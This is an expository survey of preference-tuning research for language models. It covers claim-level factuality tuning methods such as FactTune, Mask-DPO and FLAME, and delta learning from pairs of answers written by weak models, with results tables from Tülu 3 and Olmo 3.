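A long answer can be partly right, as when a biography gives the correct birthplace but the wrong university. When a trainer compares two biographies, both therefore usually contain errors. Factuality tuning trains a model to make fewer false claims, often with DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer is the more accurate one. Yao and colleagues' biography task is an example of this.

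Pairs in which both answers contain errors arise without any filtering. One version of Llama 2 7B made about 17 claims per short biography, of which 70% were correct. If its errors were independent, only about 0.2% of its biographies would be free of them. Real errors cluster, so the true share is probably higher, but in most pairs both biographies would still contain errors.

### Scoring answers claim by claim

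That model comes from *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), in which Tian, Mitchell and colleagues built training pairs without human labels. Llama 1 7B wrote ten biographies of each of 296 people and six answers to each of 900 questions about medical conditions. GPT-3.5 then split every response into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951", and the researchers scored each claim in two ways.

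The retrieval method, FactScore, uses a small model to check what share of an answer's claims the relevant Wikipedia article supports. The biography proxy of Yao and colleagues works like this too.

The confidence method needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim in an answer into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and Llama replies to it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of replies in the largest matching group, and the full answer's score is the average of its claims' scores. The method does not check whether the largest group agrees with the claim. If a biography calls Ma a flautist and Llama replies "cello" 18 times out of 20, the false claim scores 0.9. The method therefore favours claims about subjects on which Llama's replies are consistent, even if the claims are wrong.

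Tian and colleagues paired every answer with every other answer to the same prompt and dropped ties. This left up to 13,320 pairs for biographies and 13,500 for medicine. They ran SFT on all the answers and then DPO on the pairs. The table shows the average number of claims per answer for Llama 2 7B, on people and medical conditions not in the training data.

| Training | Biographies, correct | Biographies, incorrect | Medicine, correct | Medicine, incorrect |
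|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| DPO with retrieval scores | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| DPO with confidence scores | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

Retrieval scores and confidence scores both reduced errors, but only retrieval scores also increased the number of correct claims. Llama 1 showed the same difference on biographies. On medicine, confidence scores gave Llama 1 more correct claims but also slightly more incorrect ones (6.9, up from 6.3).

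Tian and colleagues used FactScore both to label the pairs and to grade the results, so they also asked people to check answers from Llama 1. After tuning on pairs labelled with retrieval scores, accuracy as judged by these people rose from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medicine. Sentences also became simpler and less conversational, and some biographies no longer followed chronological order.

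The gains were smaller when training began from Llama 2 Chat, which had already been preference-tuned. With retrieval scores, incorrect claims fell from 6.4 to 4.1 per biography but only from 5.5 to 5.3 per medical answer. Current chat models have also been preference-tuned, so these results are probably a better guide to what the method would do today.

Ordinary preference data don't include scores for individual claims, and their labels may favour answers that are persuasive but wrong. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) corrects such labels with F-DPO, which marks each answer as factual or not, swaps pairs where the less factual answer was preferred, and adds a margin to the loss when the two answers differ in factuality. But a yes-or-no mark can't rank two biographies that both contain errors, so partly wrong answers still need a finer score.

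### One label for a whole answer

Even a correct ordering of two biographies says little about their individual sentences. The logarithm for the chosen answer in the DPO loss, $\rho_c$, is a sum over its sentences $s_1,\dots,s_N$:

$$\rho_c=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho_{c,i},\qquad \rho_{c,i}=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i\mid x,s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_i\mid x,s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})}$$

DPO gives every sentence in an answer the same weight. It raises the log-probability of every sentence in the chosen answer, including the false ones, and lowers that of every sentence in the rejected answer, including the true ones.

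Suppose a model writes two biographies of Marie Curie. The chosen one has three true sentences out of four, and the rejected one has two. The table gives invented changes in each sentence's log-probability after some training, and how much each change adds to the gap in the loss.

| Answer | Sentence | True? | Change | Added to the gap in DPO | Added if misleading sentences are left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
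| Chosen | She was born in Warsaw. | yes | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chosen | She studied in Paris. | yes | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chosen | She won two Nobel Prizes. | yes | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chosen | She died in London. | no | +2 | 2 | 0 |
| Rejected | She was born in Vienna. | no | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejected | She discovered polonium. | yes | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Rejected | She taught at Oxford. | no | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejected | She died in 1934. | yes | −2 | 2 | 0 |
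| Total | | | | 11 | 5 |

With $\beta=0.1$, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.29. More than half of the gap comes from making the false sentence about London more likely and the true ones about polonium and 1934 less likely.

Training on many pairs can cancel some of this. If a trainer ranks ten answers without ties and uses every pair, the answer ranked $k$ is chosen $10-k$ times and rejected $k-1$ times, so its sentences get a net push of $11-2k$ at the first step. A false claim that appears in the answers ranked 3, 7, 8 and 10 gets $5-3-5-9=-12$, so its probability falls. But a false claim that appears only in the best answer gets $+9$. Whole-answer labels can therefore correct common errors while reinforcing rare ones in otherwise good answers.

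### Mask-DPO

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, remove the misleading sentences from the loss. Let $T_c$ be the sentences in the chosen answer that an automatic annotator labels correct, and $F_r$ the sentences in the rejected answer that it labels false. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Mask}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{i\in T_c}\rho_{c,i}-\beta\sum_{j\in F_r}\rho_{r,j}\Big)\right]$$

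In the Curie example, only five sentences count, as in the last column, and the loss is 0.47. The gradient no longer directly raises the probability of the sentence about London, but it doesn't lower that probability either. The sentence also stays in the context, so if a true sentence came after it, the model would learn to write the true sentence after a false one.

The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 8,046 questions on 2,682 topics. The model answered each question 32 times, and an annotator called ANAH-v2 labelled every sentence. For each question, the answers with the highest and lowest shares of correct sentences formed a pair. The next table shows results on 177 questions about other topics. FactTune is Tian and colleagues' method, which Gu and colleagues ran on the same starting model.

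| Training | Sentences labelled correct | Sentences labelled false | ANAH-v2 score | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 461 | 476 | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| FactTune | 657 | 499 | 56.8% | 22.7% |
| DPO | 447 | 206 | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| Mask-DPO | 548 | 161 | 77.5% | 25.6% |

The mask added 9.1 points to DPO's score under ANAH-v2 and 2.1 points under FactScore, but ANAH-v2 had also labelled the training data. The choice of annotator mattered too. FactTune and the DPO baseline both use unmasked DPO, but FactTune uses labels from FactScore, and it scored lower than the baseline on both measures.

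ANAH-v2 scoring also counts a sentence with no factual content as correct. A sample answer from the trained model includes the line "Here are some key facts about hei-tiki", which would count in its favour. By FactScore's count, correct facts per answer barely changed (5.95 before training, 5.90 after), while incorrect ones fell from 21.3 to 18.6.

Gu and colleagues also tried DPO-Positive, which penalises any fall in the chosen answer's probability. It produced more correct sentences than DPO (593) but also more false ones (291), and scored slightly lower (67.1%). This is what one would expect from a loss that preserves the errors in a partly wrong answer along with the correct parts, but they tried only one setting.

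### Better answers from elsewhere can do harm

DPO can make a model less accurate even when the chosen answers are more accurate than the rejected ones. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, tested this with Llama 2 7B on biographies. Letting the model look up information raised its FactScore from 39.1% to 55.4%, so they used the biographies written with retrieval as the chosen answers and those written without it as the rejected answers. After DPO, the model scored 23.5% without retrieval, and its incorrect claims rose from 23.7 to 34.9 per biography.

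DPO on pairs of the model's own unaided answers, ranked by FactScore, worked better. It scored 41.6%, compared with 37.9% for SFT on unaided answers. Lin and colleagues suggest that the retrieved answers contained facts the model hadn't learned, so training on them made it more likely to produce unfamiliar claims.

Gu and colleagues found the same effect. When the model had a reference document while writing the chosen answers but not the rejected ones, training lowered its ANAH-v2 score from 49.2% to 39.4%, and the model wrote more than twice as many sentences as before. It seems to have learned to write at length, as if it still had the document. So for factuality, a partly wrong answer from the model itself can be a better training target than a more accurate one that relies on information the model lacks.

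### Fewer errors, but also fewer facts

A model can make fewer errors because it recalls facts more reliably or because it leaves out uncertain claims. Precision, the share of claims that are correct, can't distinguish the two. An answer with four correct claims out of five has a precision of 80%, and one with 30 out of 40 has 75%, so ranking by precision puts the shorter answer first.

Lin and colleagues saw this trade-off with Llama 2 70B. DPO on factuality pairs alone reduced the number of both correct and incorrect claims in biographies. Their full method, FLAME, used the model's own answers to factual prompts in SFT and combined the factuality pairs with pairs ranked by helpfulness. Compared with ordinary SFT and DPO, FLAME led to slightly more correct claims and considerably fewer incorrect ones. In one example, the FLAME model wrote a relatively short biography of a little-known actress,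 while the ordinarily tuned model wrote a long one full of errors.

The table below gives counts from these experiments and from Gu and colleagues. The studies used different models and fact-checkers, so counts are comparable only within a row.

| Change in training | Correct claims per biography | Incorrect claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| SFT → SFT and factuality-only DPO | 21.1 → 19.8 | 26.8 → 23.9 |
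| Ordinary SFT and DPO → FLAME | 24.6 → 25.9 | 35.0 → 28.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct → FactTune | 16.8 → 15.9 | 31.6 → 24.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct → Mask-DPO | 16.8 → 12.2 | 31.6 → 15.2 |

Mask-DPO raised the FactScore on biographies from 30.3% to 39.4%, but its answers contained 43% fewer claims. The cut was selective, since incorrect claims made up about 78% of the net reduction, compared with the 65% expected from random deletion. Learning when to omit a claim is useful, but the answers also lost more than a quarter of their correct claims. FactTune reached 38.0% and kept nearly all of the correct claims.

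Gu and colleagues argue that training changed the model's internal knowledge, and support this by comparing the best of many sampled answers from the trained and original models. With one sample, the trained model led by 22.9 points. They say the lead does not gradually disappear with more samples, but it had shrunk to 13.1 points by 256 samples. The original model's best answer out of 16 scored 73.4%, above the trained model's 70.7% with one sample, so much of the gain could come from producing good answers more often. The remaining lead is some evidence of a deeper change, but the best answer is chosen by its share of correct sentences, which also favours short answers and sentences without facts.

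### Rewarding detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried to stop DPO from teaching the model to write shorter answers. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with SFT on examples of reasoning about facts. For DPO, they sampled ten answers per question and kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most about 10%. The table shows averages over six benchmarks. Supported claims are those that web search results confirm, and the win rate is how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

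| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT and DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT and GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

DPO raised precision and restored the detail that SFT had removed, yet the judge rated the answers lower. This may be because true claims can be irrelevant. In an early reinforcement learning run, a model answered a question about Leon Wildes by saying that he was an immigration attorney and then listing facts about immigration law.

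For the GRPO run, Chen and colleagues added a reward for answers that a judge preferred to the original model's. Without it, GRPO gave slightly higher precision (69.7%) and more supported claims (30.0), but the win rate was 43.5%. Adding a reward for the number of supported claims raised precision to 74.5% and the count to 38.3, but lowered the win rate further, to 36.9%. Claim counts can therefore overstate how much useful information a model has learned to give.

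In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured detail by recall, which compares the number of supported claims with a fixed target. When they rewarded Qwen2.5 14B only for truthfulness, precision on one benchmark rose from 43.5% to 72.4%, but recall fell from 66.1% to 36.9%. They then added a reward for covering a checklist of facts, which they collected from eight of the model's own answers and verified against Wikipedia. With both rewards, precision was 55.2% and recall 68.1%.

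The checklist idea also helped DPO. Starting from another version of the model, DPO on pairs ranked by FactScore raised precision from 53.2% to 53.8%, while DPO on pairs ranked by truthfulness and checklist coverage raised it to 58.4%. Recall stayed at about 50% in both cases. Li and colleagues aim for the model to state more of what it already knows and less of what it doesn't, and they do not claim to teach it new facts.

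### What an independent comparison found

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five methods, including FLAME and the GRPO method of Chen and colleagues, but none reproduced in full. When they ran FLAME in its original setting, it scored 54.2% on biography FactScore, above the published 47.9%. But a judge preferred its answers to those of the ordinarily tuned model only 37.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% in the original paper. Amatya and colleagues had to replace the original judge and reward models, which could explain part of the difference.

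They then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each method and tested all the models the same way. On biographies, FLAME reduced the number of claims from 27.6 to 23.5 and the number of supported claims from 12.0 to 10.6. Precision was 33.8%, compared with 35.1% for the untrained model, so the answers were shorter but no more accurate.

FactAlign, another of the five methods, labels individual sentences as well as whole answers. It uses Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which needs no pairs. On biographies its precision was 34.3%, again no better than the untrained model's. Sentence-level labels therefore do not guarantee an improvement, although this result may not carry over to Mask-DPO, which uses a different loss.

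FAITH, a reinforcement learning method, had the highest precision on biographies, 37.4%, but its answers had shrunk to an average of 0.6 claims. Refusals can similarly raise accuracy on short questions. Of 1,000 questions from the SimpleQA benchmark, the untrained model attempted 188 and got 34 right, while FLAME attempted 149 and got 32 right. Accuracy on attempted questions rose from 18.1% to 21.5%, even though FLAME gave two fewer correct answers. Refusing 39 of the attempted questions at random would have lost about seven correct answers, so FLAME may have learned something about which questions to avoid, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

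Relevance was a problem for every method that produced long answers. About two fifths of these answers contained supported claims that did not address the prompt. Removing these claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general factual questions.

This comparison does not rule out real gains. Amatya and colleagues trained each model once, adjusted only a small set of added weights, and used smaller training budgets than the original papers, running GRPO for only a tenth of the published number of steps. The measurements are also imprecise. When they checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the methods changed. In a human audit, the automatic checker was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so many "unsupported" claims were probably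 true. Mask-DPO was not among the five methods, so there is still no independent test of its gains here.

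## Post-training on pairs from two weak models

Post-training turns a language model trained on raw text into a usable assistant, and usually includes preference tuning. Geng and colleagues asked whether preference pairs can improve a model that is already about as good as the models that wrote the chosen answers. Their delta learning hypothesis predicts that such pairs can help, because the model learns from the difference in quality (the delta) between the two answers in each pair. SFT on the same chosen answers should not help, because the model would learn to imitate answers no better than its own.

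### Three bold headings over two

In the simplest test, an answer's quality is the number of bold headings it contains. Geng and colleagues had Llama 3.2 3B Instruct write answers with an exact number of headings, then trained the same model on about 16,000 examples. Before training, the model used 5.9 headings on average when a prompt asked for headings without giving a number.

| Training | Headings in chosen answer | Headings in rejected answer | Average afterwards |
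|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

No answer in the 3-over-2 pairs had more than three headings, so imitation cannot explain the rise to 81.1. Reversing the labels reversed the effect, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect. The rise was therefore caused by the difference between the answers, not by preference tuning itself.

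However, an answer with 81 headings is useless. The trained model put nearly every word in bold, and parts of its text no longer made sense. A preference for three headings over two favours more headings without setting a limit, and the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the answers' probabilities widens. SFT also overshot in one run, producing 24.6 headings when the data had nine, so the training settings may have contributed. Geng and colleagues chose the settings using validation data. If they picked the runs with the most headings, they would have favoured extreme results.

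Overshooting can also harm a model that learns from wrong answers. Suppose the correct value is 45, and the training pairs have 50 as the preferred estimate and 60 as the rejected one. A model that learns to give lower estimates gets closer at first, but it may then pass 45 and end up further away than it started. Similarly, a model that learns to favour shorter routes could start to include links that don't exist. Validation questions with reference answers would show when to stop training, but the hardest tasks have no reference answers.

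### Old answers and newer students

Geng and colleagues used UltraFeedback to test general quality. They removed every answer from models rated above 1100 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between pairs of chatbots. The best remaining model was rated 1091, below both students, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct (1103) and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (1176). The table shows averages over eight benchmarks.

| Student | Before training | SFT on chosen answers | DPO on the pairs |
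|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT did the most damage to the larger student's ability to follow instructions. Its score on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, fell from 78.2 to 59.9 after SFT but rose to 81.1 after DPO. The average gains from DPO were modest, though, and while the answers came from weak models, the labels came from GPT-4, a much stronger model than either student.

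### A model's own answers over a smaller model's

In another experiment, Geng and colleagues removed the judge. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct each answer 50,000 prompts, then trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers to the 3B model's. No chosen answer could therefore be better than what the 8B model already produced.

DPO raised the student's average from 63.9 to 64.3, with gains on seven of eight benchmarks. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain could easily be due to chance. The 1.1-point difference between the two label orders is better evidence, because those runs used the same answers and differed mainly in the labels. Yao and colleagues' experiments on wrong answers lacked this kind of control.

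Lee and colleagues found that which answer was preferred mattered less when both came from the same model. They trained Nemotron 8B, which scored about 71.1% beforehand, on pairs of Nemotron 4B's solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems. Its score rose to 73.0% when right solutions were preferred to wrong ones, and to 71.9% when both solutions in each pair were wrong. Preferring wrong solutions to right ones gave a score between those two.

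This weakens the case that the wrong-over-wrong gain came from learning which error was less serious. The order within those pairs appears to have been arbitrary, and even deliberately reversed pairs improved the student. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the useful signal lies in the quality of the reasoning, not in the final answer. But that explanation also requires the chosen answer to have the better reasoning more often than not, which an arbitrary order does not ensure. The gain could instead come from training on mathematical solutions in general, or from chance.

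### Replacing the Tülu 3 preference data

Geng and colleagues then applied their method to Tülu 3, a full, openly documented post-training recipe whose preference data cover 271,000 prompts. In the original recipe, models with up to about 70 billion parameters generated many of the answers, and GPT-4o scored them for roughly $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but replaced the answers and labels. A model with at most 3 billion parameters generated every chosen answer, and the next smaller model in the same family generated the rejected one. With a 3B model, generating the chosen answers took about 6% of the original computation.

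The next table gives averages over 11 benchmarks, both for the models that wrote the answers and for the student after DPO.

| Preference data | Chosen model | Rejected model | Student after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | several, many stronger | several | 63.0 |

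The best weak pairs and the original data effectively tied. The weak pairs' 0.4-point lead comes entirely from AlpacaEval 2, and both average 66.1 on the other ten benchmarks. The weak pairs' score of 63.4 is the best of five random seeds, but the Tülu 3 developers also picked their best seed. The result held for a second student, OLMo 2 7B after SFT, which rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the weak pairs and to 54.8 with its original preference data.

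These averages hide large differences between subjects. Qwen 2.5 3B scores 63.1 on MATH, twice the student's 31.2, and even the 1.5B model that wrote the rejected answers scores 41.6. The student's rise to 42.6 on MATH may therefore be ordinary learning from models better at mathematics.

The pairs from Qwen 1.5B and 0.5B give a stricter test on GSM8K, where those models score 66.2 and 39.2. The student already scored 76.0, well above both, and improved to 79.8. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, it rose from 69.2 to 70.8 after training on pairs whose chosen answers came from a model that scores 45.9. These gains are smaller than the headline result but fit the hypothesis better.

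### Using model size as the label

Labelling the larger model's answer as the better one requires no judge or reference answer. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o label the pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B, its labels matched this size rule on 80.5% of them. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the size rule. The main shortfall was on AlpacaEval 2, which penalises length. The student trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer, probably because GPT-4o favoured long answers.

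Agreement with a judge does not show what kind of difference a pair contains. Geng and colleagues print three examples:

- One prompt asks how many of 30 cupcakes remain after 26 people take one each. The chosen answer is 4 and the rejected answer is 6, so this is a right-over-wrong pair.
- Another asks whether "thrifty" correctly describes someone who haggled over a used car. Both models say yes, but only the chosen answer explains why.
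- The third asks when humans first settled. The chosen answer places the Levant in Europe, and the rejected one discusses whether humans were on Earth before the solar system formed. Both contain errors, and the chosen answer is clearly less wrong.

Many differences between the paired answers have little to do with correctness. The smallest models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, which may be why Qwen 0.5B's answers averaged 1,318 tokens and Qwen 1.5B's averaged 777. A student could learn from such pairs to finish its answers instead of repeating itself.

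Weak models are often right, which limits how many pairs can contain two wrong answers. Qwen 1.5B's accuracy on GSM8K is 27 percentage points higher than Qwen 0.5B's, so on similar problems at least 27% of their pairs must rank a right answer above a wrong one. The share with two wrong answers could be higher on harder problems. Llama 3.2 3B fails about 60% of MATH problems, so up to about 60% of its pairs at that difficulty could contain two wrong answers.

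The results are therefore not direct evidence that a model can learn from errors alone. A direct test would be to grade the mathematical answers in these datasets against reference answers, keep only the pairs in which both answers are wrong, and train the same student on those.

### How large the gap must be

To study the size of the gap, Geng and colleagues used the seven Qwen 2.5 Instruct models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs of models and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on each dataset separately. GPT-4o scored 10,000 answers from each model on a scale from 1 to 5, and they defined the gap as the difference between two models' average scores.

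The student's results improved with the gap up to about 0.55 and then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data followed the same trend. Its chosen answers had a higher average score than Qwen 3B's (4.44 compared with 3.98), but the gaps in both datasets were already past the point where results levelled off.

The quality of the chosen answers mattered most when it was low. Pairs from Qwen 1.5B and 0.5B helped less than the gap between the two models predicted, which Geng and colleagues attribute to the chosen model being much weaker than the student. Once the chosen model was about as good as the student, stronger ones added little. This finding is fairly convincing because the comparison used the best dataset for each chosen model, which should have favoured the 72B model: it could be paired with six smaller models, and the 1.5B model with only one. SFT, by contrast, helped only when the answers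 came from models stronger than the student, and it helped more as those models improved. DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model beat SFT on answers from the 72B model, although the student had already had SFT on strong data.

Higher-quality chosen answers do not guarantee that the student improves. The student got worse when trained on pairs in which the 72B model's answer was chosen over the 32B or 14B model's. These are the two harmful runs mentioned earlier, in which both the chosen and rejected answers lost probability. The 32B and 14B models are also the closest in size to the 72B model, so the small size difference may have contributed.

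*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* reports another failure. Training Qwen3 8B to prefer answers from a 7-billion-parameter search model to those from the 3-billion-parameter version lowered its score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning.

Training on these pairs can also make the student less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Geng and colleagues found that the student's average resistance score fell from 90.1 to 74.7 after training on Qwen 3B over 1.5B, compared with 79.1 after training on the original Tülu 3 data. Qwen 3B itself resists jailbreaks less well than Qwen 1.5B (57.6 compared with 71.1), so choosing by size may have favoured the less safe answers. But Llama 3.2 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 3.2 1B, and training on those pairs still lowered the student's score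 to 82.0. Geng and colleagues also suspect the training prompts, which all these datasets share, and that explanation fits the Llama result better.

### Does the quality of the chosen answer matter more?

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that DPO depends mainly on the quality of the chosen answers and much less on the rejected ones. They used the same student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and prompts from UltraFeedback and Open Assistant 2, a smaller collection of conversations. For each prompt, a reward model sorted five answers into quality levels. The table shows the average score on five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, general instructions, knowledge, checkable instructions and truthfulness.

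| Chosen | Rejected | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 54.5 | 54.5 |
| Low | Worst | 59.8 | 53.5 |
| Medium | Worst | 60.2 | 55.0 |
| High | Worst | 62.5 | 54.9 |
| Best | Worst | 64.3 | 56.6 |
| Best | Low | 62.8 | 56.1 |
| Best | Medium | 62.8 | 56.4 |
| Best | High | 62.0 | 56.1 |

On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen answer from low to best added 4.4 points, and making the rejected answer worse, from high to worst, added 2.3. Even the low-over-worst pairs raised the average by 5.3 points, as the delta learning hypothesis would predict. On Open Assistant 2, low-over-worst pairs lowered the average by 1.0 point, mainly because the student became worse at following checkable instructions.

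Improving the chosen answer while the rejected one stays fixed also widens the quality gap between them, so Pan and colleagues tested the two effects separately. With the gap held roughly constant, better chosen answers raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 8.7 points in one case and 7.1 in another. With identical chosen answers, a wider gap raised it by only 1.4 and 0.8 points. This is good evidence that the quality of the chosen answers mattered more than the gap on that benchmark. Better chosen answers raised GSM8K scores by less, 0.7 and 2.8 points, so they may improve a model's appeal to a judge more than its correctness.

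The two sets of results may be compatible. Geng and colleagues found that a wider gap stops helping above a threshold, and that the quality of the chosen answer matters when it is below the student's level. The results would agree if Pan and colleagues' gaps were already above the threshold and their poorer chosen answers were below the student's level. This is hard to check because the two groups measured quality on different scales.

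They disagree more clearly about whether the chosen answers set a ceiling. Let $\pi_c$ be the distribution of chosen answers and $\pi_r$ that of rejected answers, and suppose the two answers in a pair are independent. Pan and colleagues prove that the model that minimises the DPO loss satisfies

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

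If the rejected answers come from the reference model and $\beta=1$, then $\pi_r$ cancels $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and the trained model becomes $\pi_c$, so it can be no better than the chosen answers. This is consistent with experiments in a related setup, where the rejected answers came from the model as it trained and DPO gave nearly the same results as SFT on the chosen answers.

Weak-over-weaker pairs differ because their rejected answers come from a model weaker than the student. Suppose the student answers a question correctly 50% of the time, the chosen model 20% and the rejected model 5%. The correct answer is then four times as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones, while wrong answers are only 0.84 times as common. If all wrong answers have that same ratio and $\beta=1$, the formula gives the student an accuracy of 83% after training, although four out of five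 chosen answers are wrong. The student can exceed the chosen model's 20% accuracy because the result depends on how common each answer is among the chosen answers relative to the rejected ones.

This calculation works only if the correct answer appears in the data. If neither model ever produces it, the ratio is zero divided by zero and the formula gives no information about that answer. A student could then improve only through shared parameters, as with other wrong-over-wrong data. The gains that Geng and colleagues found may therefore depend on the weak models sometimes producing correct answers.

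In Lee and colleagues' reasoning experiments, DPO with a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions as the chosen answers and those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family as the rejected ones worked about as well as DPO on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, labelled by correctness. SFT on the 7B model's solutions made the student worse. When they replaced the chosen model with stronger ones and kept the same rejected model, mathematics scores barely changed, but science and programming scores rose. They credit the wider gap between the chosen and rejected models, but the chosen answers also improved, so either could explain the gains.

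### When a fixed pair of models gives the label away

With a fixed pair of models, the student may also learn their formatting differences instead of better content. Curci and colleagues tested how much this matters by regenerating the answers in a preference dataset for OLMo 2 1B. The original dataset, which had answers from many models and labels from a judge, raised the student's average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. When the answers came from a single pair of models and the labels were based on model size, the average change over several pairs was −0.1 points.

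Results were similar with students from other families. During training, the students learned to separate chosen from rejected answers more reliably with single-pair data than with the original data, yet improved less on the benchmarks. They may have used length as a shortcut, since Qwen3 4B's answer was longer than Qwen3 0.6B's about 82% of the time. They may also have used formatting. On GSM8K prompts, a simple classifier that used only features such as bold text ranked a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% for another.

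Using answers from more models helped somewhat. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores and paired answers from different tiers, without a judge. For Gemma 2 2B, the average gain rose from 0.8 points with a single pair of models to 2.0. Two other students also improved, but Mistral 7B did not, and all four stayed well below their results with the original data. Curci and colleagues did not remove the formatting differences directly, so the evidence that these shortcuts caused the poor results is indirect.

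These findings conflict with the near tie that Geng and colleagues reported for OLMo 2 7B. One possible reason is that Curci and colleagues sometimes used models much stronger than the student to write both answers. In one run, for example, Gemma 2 27B and 9B wrote the answers for OLMo 2 1B, so the data was closer to the harmful 72B pairs than to weak-over-weaker data. Tuning may also matter, because Curci and colleagues chose their settings on separate evaluation data, while Geng and colleagues describe no separate validation set for their main recipe.

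### Adoption in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (2025) applies delta learning to the version of its open model family that reasons at length before it answers. It reports that further SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made this model worse, but that DPO on pairs of the same reasoning and much poorer responses gave a useful training signal. The developers made the rejected responses as poor as possible to widen the gap between them and the chosen ones. This seems at odds with the squeezing effect, which suggests rejecting mistakes that the student is likely to make, and with Pan and colleagues' finding that the rejected answer matters less.

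Olmo 3 is not an independent replication, because at least one researcher, Hamish Ivison, worked on both projects. Its chosen answers also came from a fairly strong model, so it supports the claim that contrast can help where imitation has stopped working, but not the claim that weak chosen answers are enough. The developers also continued to use judges and, according to Curci and colleagues, found that pairs labelled by a judge and pairs labelled by model size provided complementary signals.
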